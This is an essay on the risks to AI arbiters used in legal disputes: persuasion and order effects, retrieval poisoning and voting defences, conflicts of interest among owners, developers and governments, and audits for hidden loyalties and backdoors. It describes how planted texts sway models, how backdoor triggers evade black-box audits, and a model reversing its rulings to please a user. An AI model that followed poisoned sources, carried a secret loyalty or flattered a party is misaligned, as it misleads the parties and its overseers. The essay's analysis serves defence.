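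A judge that is hard to persuade can also be a bad one. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was among the least persuadable when it did minimal reasoning. But when the researchers reversed the order of the two arguments, its ruling changed 58% of the time, so it was probably doing little more than guessing. The most stable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 11% of its rulings. An operator can guard against this cheaply by running every case in both orders and sending it to a human arbitrator if the rulings differ.

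The AI judges also responded to things that lawyers may not value. Two law graduates compared arguments from the four advocates and, like the AI judges, rated GPT-5.1 highest. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are only a rough guide. The AI judges also differed from one another. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer points, while the Qwen models favoured the side that made more, so a party that knows which model will decide its case can tailor its arguments to that model.

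Paying for a better advocate isn't bribery, because the payment goes to somebody whose job is to take sides, and the opponent can read the argument and answer it. But it can be worth as much as a bribe. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 cases a year, of which 200 are close, and better briefs raise its win rate in the close cases from 50% to 62% (invented figures, though the increase is similar to the average effect in the study). The insurer gains 24 awards, whereas the 1% tilt in the earlier example would gain it 10 and require somebody to commit a crime. The insurer can also spread the cost of finding out what persuades the model over all 1,000 cases, while a homeowner has only one case.

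AI may narrow this gap too. The advocates in the study were all commercial models, and a homeowner can use a strong one for far less than a lawyer would charge. An arbitration provider could also offer both sides the same drafting assistant. The insurer would still know more about which arguments had worked before, unless the provider published its awards.

When an arbiter hears from the parties can matter more than who writes their arguments. Suttle and Lillis had the judges decide each case without arguments, then gave them an argument for the losing side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning budgets, reached the opposite result 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and the argument, but 55% of the time when it also saw its own earlier decision. It seems to have treated the argument as a complaint from a user it should please. OpenAI's models did not behave this way.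 If a model does, letting the losing party comment on a draft award could reverse sound decisions. The AAA avoids this by keeping the draft from the parties.

### Fixing the sources in advance

The parties can agree on a list of sources before a dispute arises or a bet opens. The arbiter then reads only those sources, so a stranger can't influence it by publishing a false web page. But a briber can use the list to see whom to approach. Polymarket's traders, for example, knew which map would settle their bets. It is safer to list several sources with separate staff and information, and to specify what happens if they disagree.

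For questions about the past, such as what a statute said or what timber cost last March, the operator can save copies of the sources before any party has a reason to tamper with them. A digital signature and time stamp can later prove that nobody has changed the copy, though not that the original was true. A future event has no earlier copy to save, so the arbiter can instead check the source on several days and decide only if the entry stays the same. The false advance at Myrnohrad was gone by the next morning, so even a two-day wait would probably have exposed it. That delay would annoy traders but hardly matter in an arbitration that takes months.

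Requiring a second source to confirm the first makes bribery more expensive, unless the second source copies the first. If an insider at each source faces a 10% chance of losing $2 million, as in the earlier example, bribing one costs a little over $200,000 and bribing two costs over $400,000. The chance that at least one insider is caught also rises from 10% to 19%, if the two risks are independent.

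### Five sources, two of them false

Suppose a homeowner files an insurance claim for a roof lost in a storm, and the policy pays only if gusts reached 90 km/h. The arbiter fetches five reports. Three are accurate and put the gusts at about 100 km/h. The other two, which somebody planted to help the insurer, put them at 70 km/h.

If the model reads all five texts together, it may not side with the majority. When Zou and colleagues tested this, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 44% to 54% of the time with one false text among the five, and 64% to 76% of the time with two. This is probably because the planted texts answered the question directly, whereas some of the genuine ones only touched on it.

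The arbiter could instead ask the model about each report separately and take a vote, which the true reports would win by three to two. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence like this. It splits the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers, for example by keeping only the keywords that appear in many of them. A planted passage can then affect only its own group's answer. In tests that mostly involved one planted passage among ten, this cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 10%. On one set of questions with no attack, the defence was 71% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary method. For 38% of those questions, the researchers could also prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a planted passage contained.

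Xiang and colleagues point out that a defence of this kind can work only when useful true passages outnumber false ones. Even a three-to-two majority can easily be lost. Suppose the model misreads a true report one time in ten (an invented rate) and counts it for the insurer. The homeowner wins only if the model reads all three true reports correctly, which happens with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The table compares this calculation with what Zou and colleagues measured when PaLM 2 read everything together.

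| False reports among five | Read together: share of wrong answers the attacker wanted (measured) | Read separately, then vote: share of wrong results (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44–54% | 5% |
| 2 | 64–76% | 27% |
| 3 | 78–84% | 100% |

Voting works much better than having the model read all the reports together when false reports are in the minority. It works worse when they are in the majority, because the model can't give one detailed true report more weight than three poor ones. A newer model might do better than PaLM 2 at reading the reports together, so voting may have a smaller advantage today.

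The arbiter can improve its odds by counting origins instead of documents. Planted texts tend to resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that software that sorted the fetched texts by similarity put all the planted ones in a single group in 862 of 900 test cases. Its defence removes groups that look suspicious. A milder approach would give each group one vote. In the storm example, the two false reports would then share one vote, against three for the true reports if those came from separate weather stations. The insurer would win outright only if the model misread at least two of the three true reports, a probability of about 3%. In another 24% of cases the vote would be tied, and a human arbitrator could look at the reports.

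However, similar wording doesn't prove a common origin. Three honest reports of the same storm may also resemble one another, and an attacker who knows about the sorting can vary the style of the false ones. The true reports may also share a source. If all three took their figures from one weather station, a briber could corrupt that station alone and make the vote five to nothing for the insurer. Somebody has to trace where each source gets its information, preferably when the parties agree on the list.

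Voting works for questions of fact that several outside sources can answer separately, but not for the parties' own exhibits. A contract may make sense only when read with its amendment, and a vote would favor whichever side filed more documents.

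## The interests of owners and developers, and pressure on them

The owner of an arbiter can influence its rulings without forging an exhibit or editing a map. It may lawfully rewrite the system prompt, switch to a stricter model or change the collections the arbiter searches, and the developer may lawfully retrain the underlying model. Access controls don't prevent these changes, because the owner and developer are authorised to make them. A party that wants favourable rulings can also offer the owner something nobody would call a bribe, such as a large contract or an investment.

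### When a tilt pays

An engineer who takes a bribe risks a career, while an owner risks the business. Let $G$ be what the owner gains from tilting judgments, $p$ the chance that somebody exposes the tilt, and $V$ the value of the business the owner would then lose. The tilt pays when

$$G > pV.$$

If exposure would cost a provider $40 million in future profits and the chance of exposure is 10% (both figures are invented), the expected loss is $4 million. In the earlier example, a 1% tilt was worth $5 million a year to the favoured insurer. The arbiter's owner receives only part of that gain, so the temptation depends on the size of the owner's share.

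Fees are the most ordinary source of pressure on a provider to favor one side. An insurer that brings 1,000 cases a year at $2,000 each provides $2 million in revenue and can take its cases elsewhere, while a homeowner with one claim is unlikely to bring another. The provider can see which customers stay, so fees can influence it without anyone proposing a deal. A developer that sells advertising faces similar pressure, since its largest advertisers may also be parties to disputes. The most direct source is common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in the arbiter and in a company that appears before it.

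The owner also has some control over $p$. Awards are mostly private, a small bias looks like chance, and almost any change has an innocent explanation (the new model was cheaper, or safer). The owner also usually chooses and pays the auditor.

$V$ depends on who would leave after a scandal. In consumer arbitration, the company writes the contract clause that names the provider. Customers who lose can't take their disputes elsewhere, so a scandal costs the owner little unless the companies object or a government steps in.

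### Regulatory capture

Economists studied this problem in government agencies long before AI. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation that governs them and benefit most from it, for example by using it to keep out competitors. He explained this by the difference in stakes. If a rule moves one dollar from each of 10 million customers to five firms, each firm gains $2 million, which is enough to justify hiring a team of lawyers, while each customer loses too little to bother writing a letter.

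An arbiter's standing instructions are rules of this kind. An instruction on how the model should treat undated photographs might be worth millions to an insurer and a few hundred dollars to a policyholder, who will probably learn about it only after making a claim. If an operator asks for comments on a draft prompt, most replies will come from people who work for insurers.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), modelled how capture works inside an agency. A legislature relies on the agency to find out a firm's true costs. Sometimes the agency finds proof that costs are low, which would lead the legislature to pay the firm less. The agency can't forge such proof, but it can hide it. Suppose its silence is worth $R$ to the firm, and each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm $1+\lambda$ dollars, because favours have to take a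 roundabout form such as a job years later. The legislature can prevent the deal by paying the agency a reward $s$ for reporting, where

$$s \geq \frac{R}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the agency's silence is worth $5 million to the firm and $\lambda$ is 1, a reward of $2.5 million is enough. The other remedy is to reduce $R$ by regulating so that the firm gains less from the agency's silence, even if that is less efficient.

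In an arbitration provider, the agency's counterpart is anyone who discovers that the arbiter favors one side and could conceal it. Few employers would offer that person $2.5 million to report it. A cap on claims, such as the AAA's $25,000, reduces what a party gains from concealment, though less for a party with thousands of claims than for a party with one.

### The National Arbitration Forum

The best-documented case of an arbitration provider with an interest in the outcome is that of the National Arbitration Forum, a for-profit company in Minnesota, and it involved no AI. In 2006, the company processed 214,000 debt claims against US consumers, more than any other provider. Credit card companies named it in the small print of their customer agreements. Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it in July 2009 for consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising.

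According to the State of Minnesota's *Complaint*, the Forum told the public that it was "not affiliated with any party" and did not counsel its users. Meanwhile it helped creditors draft arbitration clauses, referred them to debt collection law firms, and told them that a customer who doesn't know what to expect from arbitration "is more willing to pay".

Its owners also had a financial interest in the debts. In June 2007, Accretive, a New York group of private equity funds, paid $42 million through newly created funds named Agora for 40% of Forthright, the company that ran the Forum's casework. The purchase included the right to appoint two of Forthright's five directors. Accretive also owned 68.7% of Axiant, a debt collector that had taken over the operations of three law firms. Those firms filed 125,000 of the Forum's 214,000 claims in 2006.

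The people involved knew this would look bad. In November 2006, a Forum executive wrote that he could not "overstate our concern" about the link to one of the law firms. He proposed buying through a new fund so that no public information would connect Accretive with the investment, and he wanted a plan to undo the deal if shared ownership became a serious problem. Accretive's two directors left the board in April 2008, around the time a reporter began asking about the connection, but the state said they remained involved in running the business. *Minnesota sues a credit arbitrator, citing bias* reported that the state also accused the Forum of giving BusinessWeek an "incomplete and misleading answer" about its ownership.

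It is harder to say whether the awards themselves were unfair. San Francisco had sued the Forum in March 2008, alleging that consumers won less than 0.2% of its California hearings between January 2003 and March 2007 (Federalist Society, *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General*, 2009). But staff who reviewed hundreds of files for the House Domestic Policy Subcommittee's *Arbitration Abuse* (2009) found that creditors, or companies that had taken over their claims, had brought virtually all of the "consumer arbitrations". Many people sued over a debt do owe it. American Banker's *Minnesota Files Lawsuit Against Arbitration Company* quotes the defence that lenders win 93.8% of debt cases in arbitration and over 96% in court. Consumers did far worse in San Francisco's figures, but the cases may not be comparable, so the win rate couldn't show whether the awards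 were unfair. Minnesota based its case on ownership records and emails instead.

The Forum settled within a week. It agreed to stop administering consumer arbitrations after July 24, 2009, but could continue other work, such as disputes over internet domain names and cargo. According to the Star Tribune's *In major settlement, St. Louis Park company agrees to stop handling consumer* (2009), the Forum did not admit fault, and its chief executive blamed legal costs, the economy and uncertainty about future legislation. The profile *Lori Swanson* reports that the American Arbitration Association suspended its consumer debt collection work within days.

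The Forum stayed in consumer arbitration for more than a year after San Francisco sued it, and through a critical BusinessWeek cover story in the summer of 2008. Bad publicity alone evidently didn't drive away enough of the creditors who chose it. An attorney general who had the Forum's emails then ended its consumer arbitration business within days.

### Why a minority stake can be worse

Accretive's position shows how ownership changes the inequality. Let $T$ be what a tilt is worth to the favoured party, $a$ the fraction of it that reaches the owner, and $b$ the owner's share of the arbitration provider. The tilt pays the owner when

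$$aT > p\,bV.$$

The table keeps the invented 10% chance of exposure and $40 million business. Only Accretive's two stakes are real.

| Owner | $a$ | $b$ | The tilt pays when $T$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owner who receives 5% of the gain through fees | 0.05 | 1 | $80 million |
| Owner of the whole debt collector and the whole provider | 1 | 1 | $4 million |
| Accretive's stakes | 0.687 | 0.40 | $2.3 million |
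| Debt collector that owns 10% of the provider | 1 | 0.10 | $0.4 million |

An owner with a smaller stake in the arbiter bears less of the loss, so the last owner, with 10%, is the easiest to tempt, provided that stake gives it enough influence to tilt the awards. A rule against majority ownership would not apply to that owner. The calculation leaves out fines and damage to the collector's own reputation, which would raise every figure in the last column. It also does not show that Accretive asked for tilted awards.

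The Forum replied to Minnesota that nobody had alleged unfair proceedings, and that the independence of its arbitrators ensured fairness. Whether or not that defence was sound in 2009, it depended on arbitrators who could disagree with the owner. A provider that uses an AI arbiter writes the instructions the arbiter follows, so it could use the same defence only to the extent that a human arbitrator really reconsiders the AI's draft.

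### How companies choose their arbitrators

Companies can also gain an advantage by choosing who decides, even if they own no part of the provider. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied about 5,000 disputes between US investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator, FINRA, gives both sides a randomly generated list of arbitrators, and each side can strike some names. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, each would strike those who favoured the other, and leaning towards the industry would not affect an arbitrator's chance of selection.

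Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones on the same lists. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 in a median case. Firms got better at striking names as they gained experience, and their advantage shrank when the consumer hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

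Arbitrators are paid only when selected, so they also have a reason to favor firms. Egan and colleagues built a model in which every arbitrator starts with unbiased beliefs but wants work. Firms can see how each arbitrator leans and consumers can't, so arbitrators get work by not being struck by firms. If they cared only about money, each would be slightly friendlier to firms than the rest, until all of them leaned as far as possible. Their sense of fairness stops them well before that. Fitted to the data, the model implies that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of that increase would come from removing firms' advantage in striking names, and the rest from removing the lean that competition produces in the whole pool. A well-informed consumer could avoid the first effect but not the second.

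In this model, higher pay makes the problem worse. Doubling arbitrators' pay lowers the average award by $45,000, because being selected becomes more valuable and firms have more influence over selection. Becker and Stigler wanted to pay enforcers well so that they would have something to lose, but good pay protects a judge's honesty only if the job doesn't depend on pleasing one of the parties.

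An AI arbiter could widen the gap in knowledge between firms and consumers. A firm compiles its list of friendly human arbitrators from years of past cases, but it could run 500 old disputes through each of several AI arbiters in an afternoon, if the providers allow it or use models that anyone can buy. It would then name in its contracts the arbiter that ruled for it most often. The Wolters Kluwer experiment, in which a new version of one model ruled more often for the platform, suggests that such a search would find differences between arbiters. Even if every provider were honest and no developer intended to favour platforms, consumers would still face the arbiter least likely to rule for them. Providers that noticed which versions won business would have a reason to make later versions favour firms more.

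This is an extrapolation from human arbitrators to a market that barely exists, but consumer arbitration is a large enough business to attract providers. The AAA alone oversaw 68,000 consumer cases in 2020, about five times the number of consumer protection lawsuits filed in US courts that year.

### The developer as an interested party

The company behind the model has its own interests, and it may not know which disputes its model decides. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that judges who ask a chatbot what a contested word means give its developer a hidden influence over the law. A developer could train a model to read contracts in ways that favour its owner's companies in their many lawsuits. This would be much easier for the developer to do than for outsiders to prove.

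They asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law narrowly targeting large technology companies such as OpenAI, and it refused. When they asked the same about Anthropic, a competitor, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act. One refusal by one model is weak evidence, and it may be an accident of how a safety filter handled the company's name. Their stronger point is that a judge who got that answer could not tell whether it was an accident. The edits to Grok's prompt show that someone at a developer will sometimes act on the company's interests, or on what they think the owner would want.

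Some judges reply that a model is like a law clerk, who may also draft opinions. Curl and colleagues answer that judges vet and employ their clerks, while the developer controls the model and can alter it at any time. A judge would object to a clerk who took instructions from OpenAI, even if the clerk had never shown bias towards the company.

An arbitration provider is in a better position than a judge who uses a chatbot, because it can set its own prompt and test the model before using it. It could also refuse any case in which the developer, or a large investor in the developer, is a party. This rule would not cover cases where the developer is not a party but cares about the precedent, such as a dispute between two other companies over who owns AI-generated text. That problem is smaller in arbitration than in court, because awards are usually private and bind only the parties.

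### Diella, the minister that could not be bribed

In Albania, the government owns the AI system, Diella, which began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens obtain documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister who would oversee public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported his claim that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". A presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella. The government gave no details of human oversight or protection against tampering. A Facebook user predicted that "the stealing will continue" and that Diella would be blamed for it.

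The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which also runs the state's main digital platform, developed the system. Tirana Times describes AKSHI as an office under the prime minister's authority. In December 2025, three months after the announcement, a court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

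The investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors say that officials and businessmen chose winners in advance, inflated contract values and used threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, also reports allegations of kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The allegedly rigged tenders did not include any for Diella's development.

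These remain accusations. By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had charged the two officials but had not indicted anyone, a later step that would send the case towards trial. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, and an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. Police arrested the last fugitive on August 26. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted that the agency was still under investigation in mid-September.

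There is no evidence that anyone has tampered with Diella, which has so far done little that could be tampered with. Jakes reports in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* that it served largely as a symbol in its first year, speaking at international conferences. That may change under a new model of centralised purchasing, which Diella presented on November 17, 2026, as Kalemi (2026) reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026), Rama promised that humans would still make the decisions. But he also said that Diella would oversee the technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. It would assemble a file on each bidder from more than 40 public registers.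 Work on building the system was only about to begin.

Two of those tasks match what prosecutors say went wrong at AKSHI, where officials allegedly inflated values and chose winners in advance. Whoever controls how Diella checks specifications could let through one that only a favoured company can meet, leaving the humans who decide afterwards with no other company to choose. An error in one register might disqualify a rival. Software that hasn't been rigged could make both abuses harder, and a published record of every specification and change would help. Neither could protect a bidder who is threatened into withdrawing an appeal.

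Rama defended the existing system by saying that contracts negotiated without open competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that 23% of contracts in 2025 had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. Prosecutors accuse three businessmen of helping the scheme through false invoices and sham participation in tenders. Even if the accusations are true, Rama's figures could look good, because sham bidders make a rigged tender look competitive.

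### What governments can demand

A government can also put pressure on a private developer it doesn't own. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses the episode as part of a licensing system that exists in practice though not in law. There is no sign that officials wanted to influence any dispute. But an arbitration provider that relied on those models would have had to suspend its cases for almost three weeks or finish them with another model, which might have ruled differently. A developer that has been through this also has reason to take officials' complaints about a model's answers seriously.

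A threat works like a bribe in the earlier inequality. A developer that would lose $1 billion in sales if a government withdrew its approval gains $1 billion by keeping officials satisfied. That is far larger than any bribe in the previous examples, and the government doesn't have to spend anything. The danger is greatest when the government is a party to the case, as in tax, benefits and procurement disputes.

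Governments can apply gentler pressure as buyers. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs US agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers probably won't maintain a separate model for every customer, so a change made to satisfy federal buyers could reach private arbiters too. The order sensibly targets partisan judgments that developers deliberately build in, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. It also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A model that met these standards would be harder to bias secretly. But the agency that buys the model also judges whether it is neutral, and a vendor whose model fails can lose the contract.

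Owners can also influence lawmakers, as Stigler would have expected. According to the State of Minnesota, Accretive's managers helped the Forum prepare talking points and a plan in 2009 for lobbying Congress against a bill to restrict mandatory arbitration clauses. An owner that can weaken the law is less likely to be exposed and would suffer less if it were.

### Influence that everyone can see

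The rules in an arbiter's prompt will inevitably help one side or the other, so no arbiter could operate if all influence by an owner were wrong. That influence should be judged by whether the parties can see the rules and do anything about them.

Several developers publish documents, sometimes called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. An operator could likewise publish its rules of evidence. Suppose a builders' association runs an arbiter and announces that signed completion certificates carry great weight. A homeowner who knows this can refuse to sign until the roof is finished, argue that they signed under pressure, or insist on another arbiter. Lawyers can criticise the rule and a legislature can ban it. Parties in specialised trades have long chosen arbitrators for their knowledge of the trade's customs. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable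 Threat* similarly distinguishes admitted loyalties from hidden ones.

Disclosure is much less useful, though, to a homeowner who learns of the rule after signing the contract. The findings on arbitrator selection show that published information mostly helps parties with enough time and cases to use it. FINRA publishes arbitrators' past awards, and firms still choose better than consumers do. Open influence is easiest to defend when both parties agree to the arbiter after the dispute has arisen, with its rules in front of them. When the contract makes arbitration mandatory, disclosure alone isn't enough, and a regulator should approve the rules or give the consumer a way out.

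### What might restrain an owner

Reputation gives an established provider such as the AAA a large $V$, but it protects consumers less well when the companies that pick the provider would be happy with a slight bias in their favor. Reputation protects better when both sides are experienced, as in a dispute between an insurer and a hospital chain.

The effect of competition also depends on whether both sides know the arbitrators. A union and an employer usually both do, so an arbitrator who favors one of them soon stops getting work. If only one side knows them, competition rewards arbitrators who favor that side, and giving the parties more choice can make this worse. Egan and colleagues found that letting each side strike more names would substantially lower consumers' awards. Their results suggest that neither party should choose the arbitrator. A provider could approve several AI arbiters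 and assign one at random to each case, so that no firm could select the one most likely to favor it, though the provider would still decide which ones to approve.

Conflict-of-interest rules are the obvious answer to the Forum's case, but most were written for individual arbitrators. Rules for an AI arbiter should also cover anyone with even a small stake in the operator or the developer, and any customer that provides a large share of revenue. Self-declaration isn't enough. The Forum said in writing that it had no relationship with any party, and it had arranged its companies so that the public couldn't check. A regulator would need the power to trace ownership through intermediate funds.

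Some developers try to separate control from profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Fortune reported on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, which shows that the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote.

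A trustee without stock gains nothing when the company pleases a large customer, which removes one motive for a tilt. The trustee also loses no money if a scandal destroys the business, so $a$ and $b$ both fall in the inequality, and the trustee would have less financial reason to refuse an outside bribe. The founders' remaining 20% should still be worth enough to make them careful. Trustees and directors are not closely involved with the prompt of an arbiter that another company operates. They can dismiss an executive who orders a tilt, if they hear about it, but the trust's powers can be amended.

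A publicly run arbiter has no shareholders and does not need to keep customers. It can be subject to freedom of information laws, and cases can go to it by law instead of by a clause that one party wrote. Albania shows that public operation is not enough on its own, since the officials who ran the agency are under suspicion. It also shows a strength of public operation, because prosecutors outside the agency could investigate them and obtain a court order for their house arrest. For public tenders, the agency that runs the arbiter should therefore at least not award contracts through it or answer to the minister whose contracts the arbiter judges.

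## Audits: what outside testing can and cannot find

Albania's prosecutors had to investigate people to learn whether someone had rigged a tender. An auditor of an AI arbiter can also experiment on the judge by giving it the same case a thousand times with one detail changed. How much the auditor learns depends on access. Anyone with a list of past awards can count each bidder's wins. Testing altered cases requires an account on the system, and inspecting the weights requires a copy of the model. Inspecting the training data and change records requires the cooperation of the developer and the operator, either of whom may be under suspicion.

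### Counting wins

Suppose insurers would win a share $p_0$ of their cases under honest judging, and an auditor wants to know whether the arbiter has raised it to $p_1$. The auditor needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

past cases. With $z_\alpha=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$, the usual choices, an honest arbiter sets off a false alarm 5% of the time and a tilted one has an 80% chance of being noticed. The table applies this to an invented provider that decides 5,000 cases a year, 40 for each of 125 companies.

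| The tilt | What the auditor knows | Cases the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| All companies win 52% instead of 50% | The honest rate | 4,900 |
| All companies win 52% instead of 50% | Only the results of a similar group before an honest arbiter | 9,800 from each group |
| All companies win 51% instead of 50% | The honest rate | 19,600 |
| One company wins 70% instead of 50% | The honest rate, and which company to suspect | 47 of that company's |
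| One company wins 70% instead of 50% | The honest rate, but not which company to suspect | 116 of that company's |

A year of results is enough to detect a two-point tilt towards companies in general. A one-point tilt takes almost four years to detect, because halving the tilt quadruples the number of cases needed. In practice, the hard part is working out how often companies would win before an honest arbiter, as it was with the National Arbitration Forum's debt cases.

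A favour kept for one company is much harder to detect. If the company wins 70% of its 40 cases a year, it gets 28 awards instead of 20, which raises the win rate of all companies together by 0.16 percentage points. An honest company has about a 1 in 120 chance of winning at least 28, so the auditor should expect about one of the other 124 companies to do so by luck. To avoid mistaking luck for favour across all 125 companies, the auditor has to set a much stricter standard for each, and then needs almost three years of cases to detect the favoured one. At $100,000 a case, that company would have gained about $2.4 million by then.

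Auditors who use outcome statistics can therefore detect broad bias, but they miss favouritism toward a single party unless it is blatant or someone already suspects that party. They also need the outcomes, and often only the provider has the full list.

### Exchanging the names

An auditor who can submit cases can test for favoritism without knowing how often the insurer would win before an honest arbiter. The auditor submits a file twice, once with the insurer's real name and once with an invented one, and compares the rulings. Only the name changes, so any difference comes from either the name or randomness in the model's output.

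This takes far fewer cases than counting wins. Suppose randomness changes 2% of rulings between runs, half in each direction, and the insurer's name gives it two extra wins per hundred cases. Among 780 files, the auditor would expect the insurer to win about 23 only under its own name and 8 only under the invented one. Testing 780 files would give the auditor the same 80% chance of detecting the effect as counting wins in 4,900 past cases. Testing all 125 companies this way would take 195,000 runs. At a hypothetical 50 cents each, they would cost just under $100,000, which a large provider could afford every year.

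An auditor who swaps one company's name for another must also swap every other detail that identifies the company. Even then, the test finds only favouritism that depends on who the company is. If somebody rewrites the burden of proof to help insurers, the arbiter will rule for the insurer under either name and appear fair. To find this bias, the auditor needs an independent view of the right result, such as rulings by several human arbitrators on the same files.

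An AI judge may also favour a party only when a cue appears alongside the party's name, such as a phrase in a filing or a certain type of claim. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, swapping in other names singled out the favoured politician only when the auditors already knew both the beneficiary and the cue. Trying 20 possible cues with each of the 125 companies would take 3.9 million runs and cost about $2 million, and the list might not include the real cue.

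### Questioning the model

If the auditor has no idea what the cue is, the simplest approach is to run many ordinary cases and hope to meet it. When a trigger occurs in a share $r$ of cases, the chance of missing it in $n$ random ones is $(1-r)^n$. That falls to 5% at

$$n\approx\frac{3}{r},$$

or about 30,000 cases for a trigger that occurs once in 10,000. Meeting the trigger once helps only if the ruling is plainly absurd. If the trigger just raises the party's chances from 50% to 70%, the auditor needs 47 triggered cases, and so about 470,000 random ones. A code word that only a bribed party's lawyers use will not appear in the test cases at all.

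The auditor can also ask the model whether it favours anybody, or have a second AI system hold long conversations with it to draw the behaviour out. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well auditors do this by having some teams train models with hidden objectives and others look for them, with different levels of access. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, while methods that examined the model's internal activity could recover the objective. Lamerton and Roger's own tests, published in May 2026, had similar results. Black-box audits mostly missed narrow secret loyalties in small models, and inspecting the training data worked better.

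The auditor of a working arbiter, unlike the auditors in such exercises, doesn't know whether there is anything to find. After a month without a result, the auditor can't tell whether the arbiter is honest or has a well-hidden bias towards someone.

### Scanning the weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner that looks for backdoors without being given the trigger or its effect. It relies on three signatures that the researchers found in backdoored models.

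One signature of a backdoor appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. When a trigger is present, the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output varies much less than usual, converging on the planted response. A second signature is that a backdoored model, given only the special markers that normally frame a conversation, tends to reproduce pieces of the data used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger. The third is that part of a trigger phrase often activates the backdoor too, and in some models a single token is enough.

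The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, then picks out recurring fragments and scores each against the signatures. It returns a ranked list of possible triggers. The researchers tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors they had added. Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no figure in the announcement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a harder task, in which the backdoor made models write insecure code and the output therefore varied. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of the six models.

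The missing error rate matters to an operator choosing among many models. Suppose 5 of 1,000 models have backdoors, and the scanner catches four of them but also flags 2% of the clean ones (all invented figures). It would flag about 24 models, about 20 of them clean. That is still useful if somebody examines the flagged models, but a flag alone would prove little in a dispute about whether to set aside an award.

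The scanner is also poorly suited to testing an arbiter, because it works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and a tilted award would be different in every case. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a backdoor triggered by a topic and tone, obsessive talk about Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced unprompted, only one was related to the backdoor. Generating more text is easy, so this rarity alone doesn't rule out the method. Recognising the relevant sample is harder, but the result there was more hopeful, as the paper's own scoring method ranked it second out of 512. However, the samples ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, and an auditor who didn't already know what the backdoor was might have dismissed all three.

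Inspecting a model's internals seems more reliable when the auditor already suspects a particular trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It separated the models' internal activity into features and used them to distinguish triggered prompts from similar ones almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger from the start, and the features that detected it did not necessarily control the language switch. An auditor could use such methods to confirm a suspicion about a particular phrase or company, and perhaps to disable the model's response to it.

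All of this requires access to the model's weights. The AAA's arbiter runs on OpenAI's models, so an outside auditor can scan them only if OpenAI grants access.

### Reading the training data and the change records

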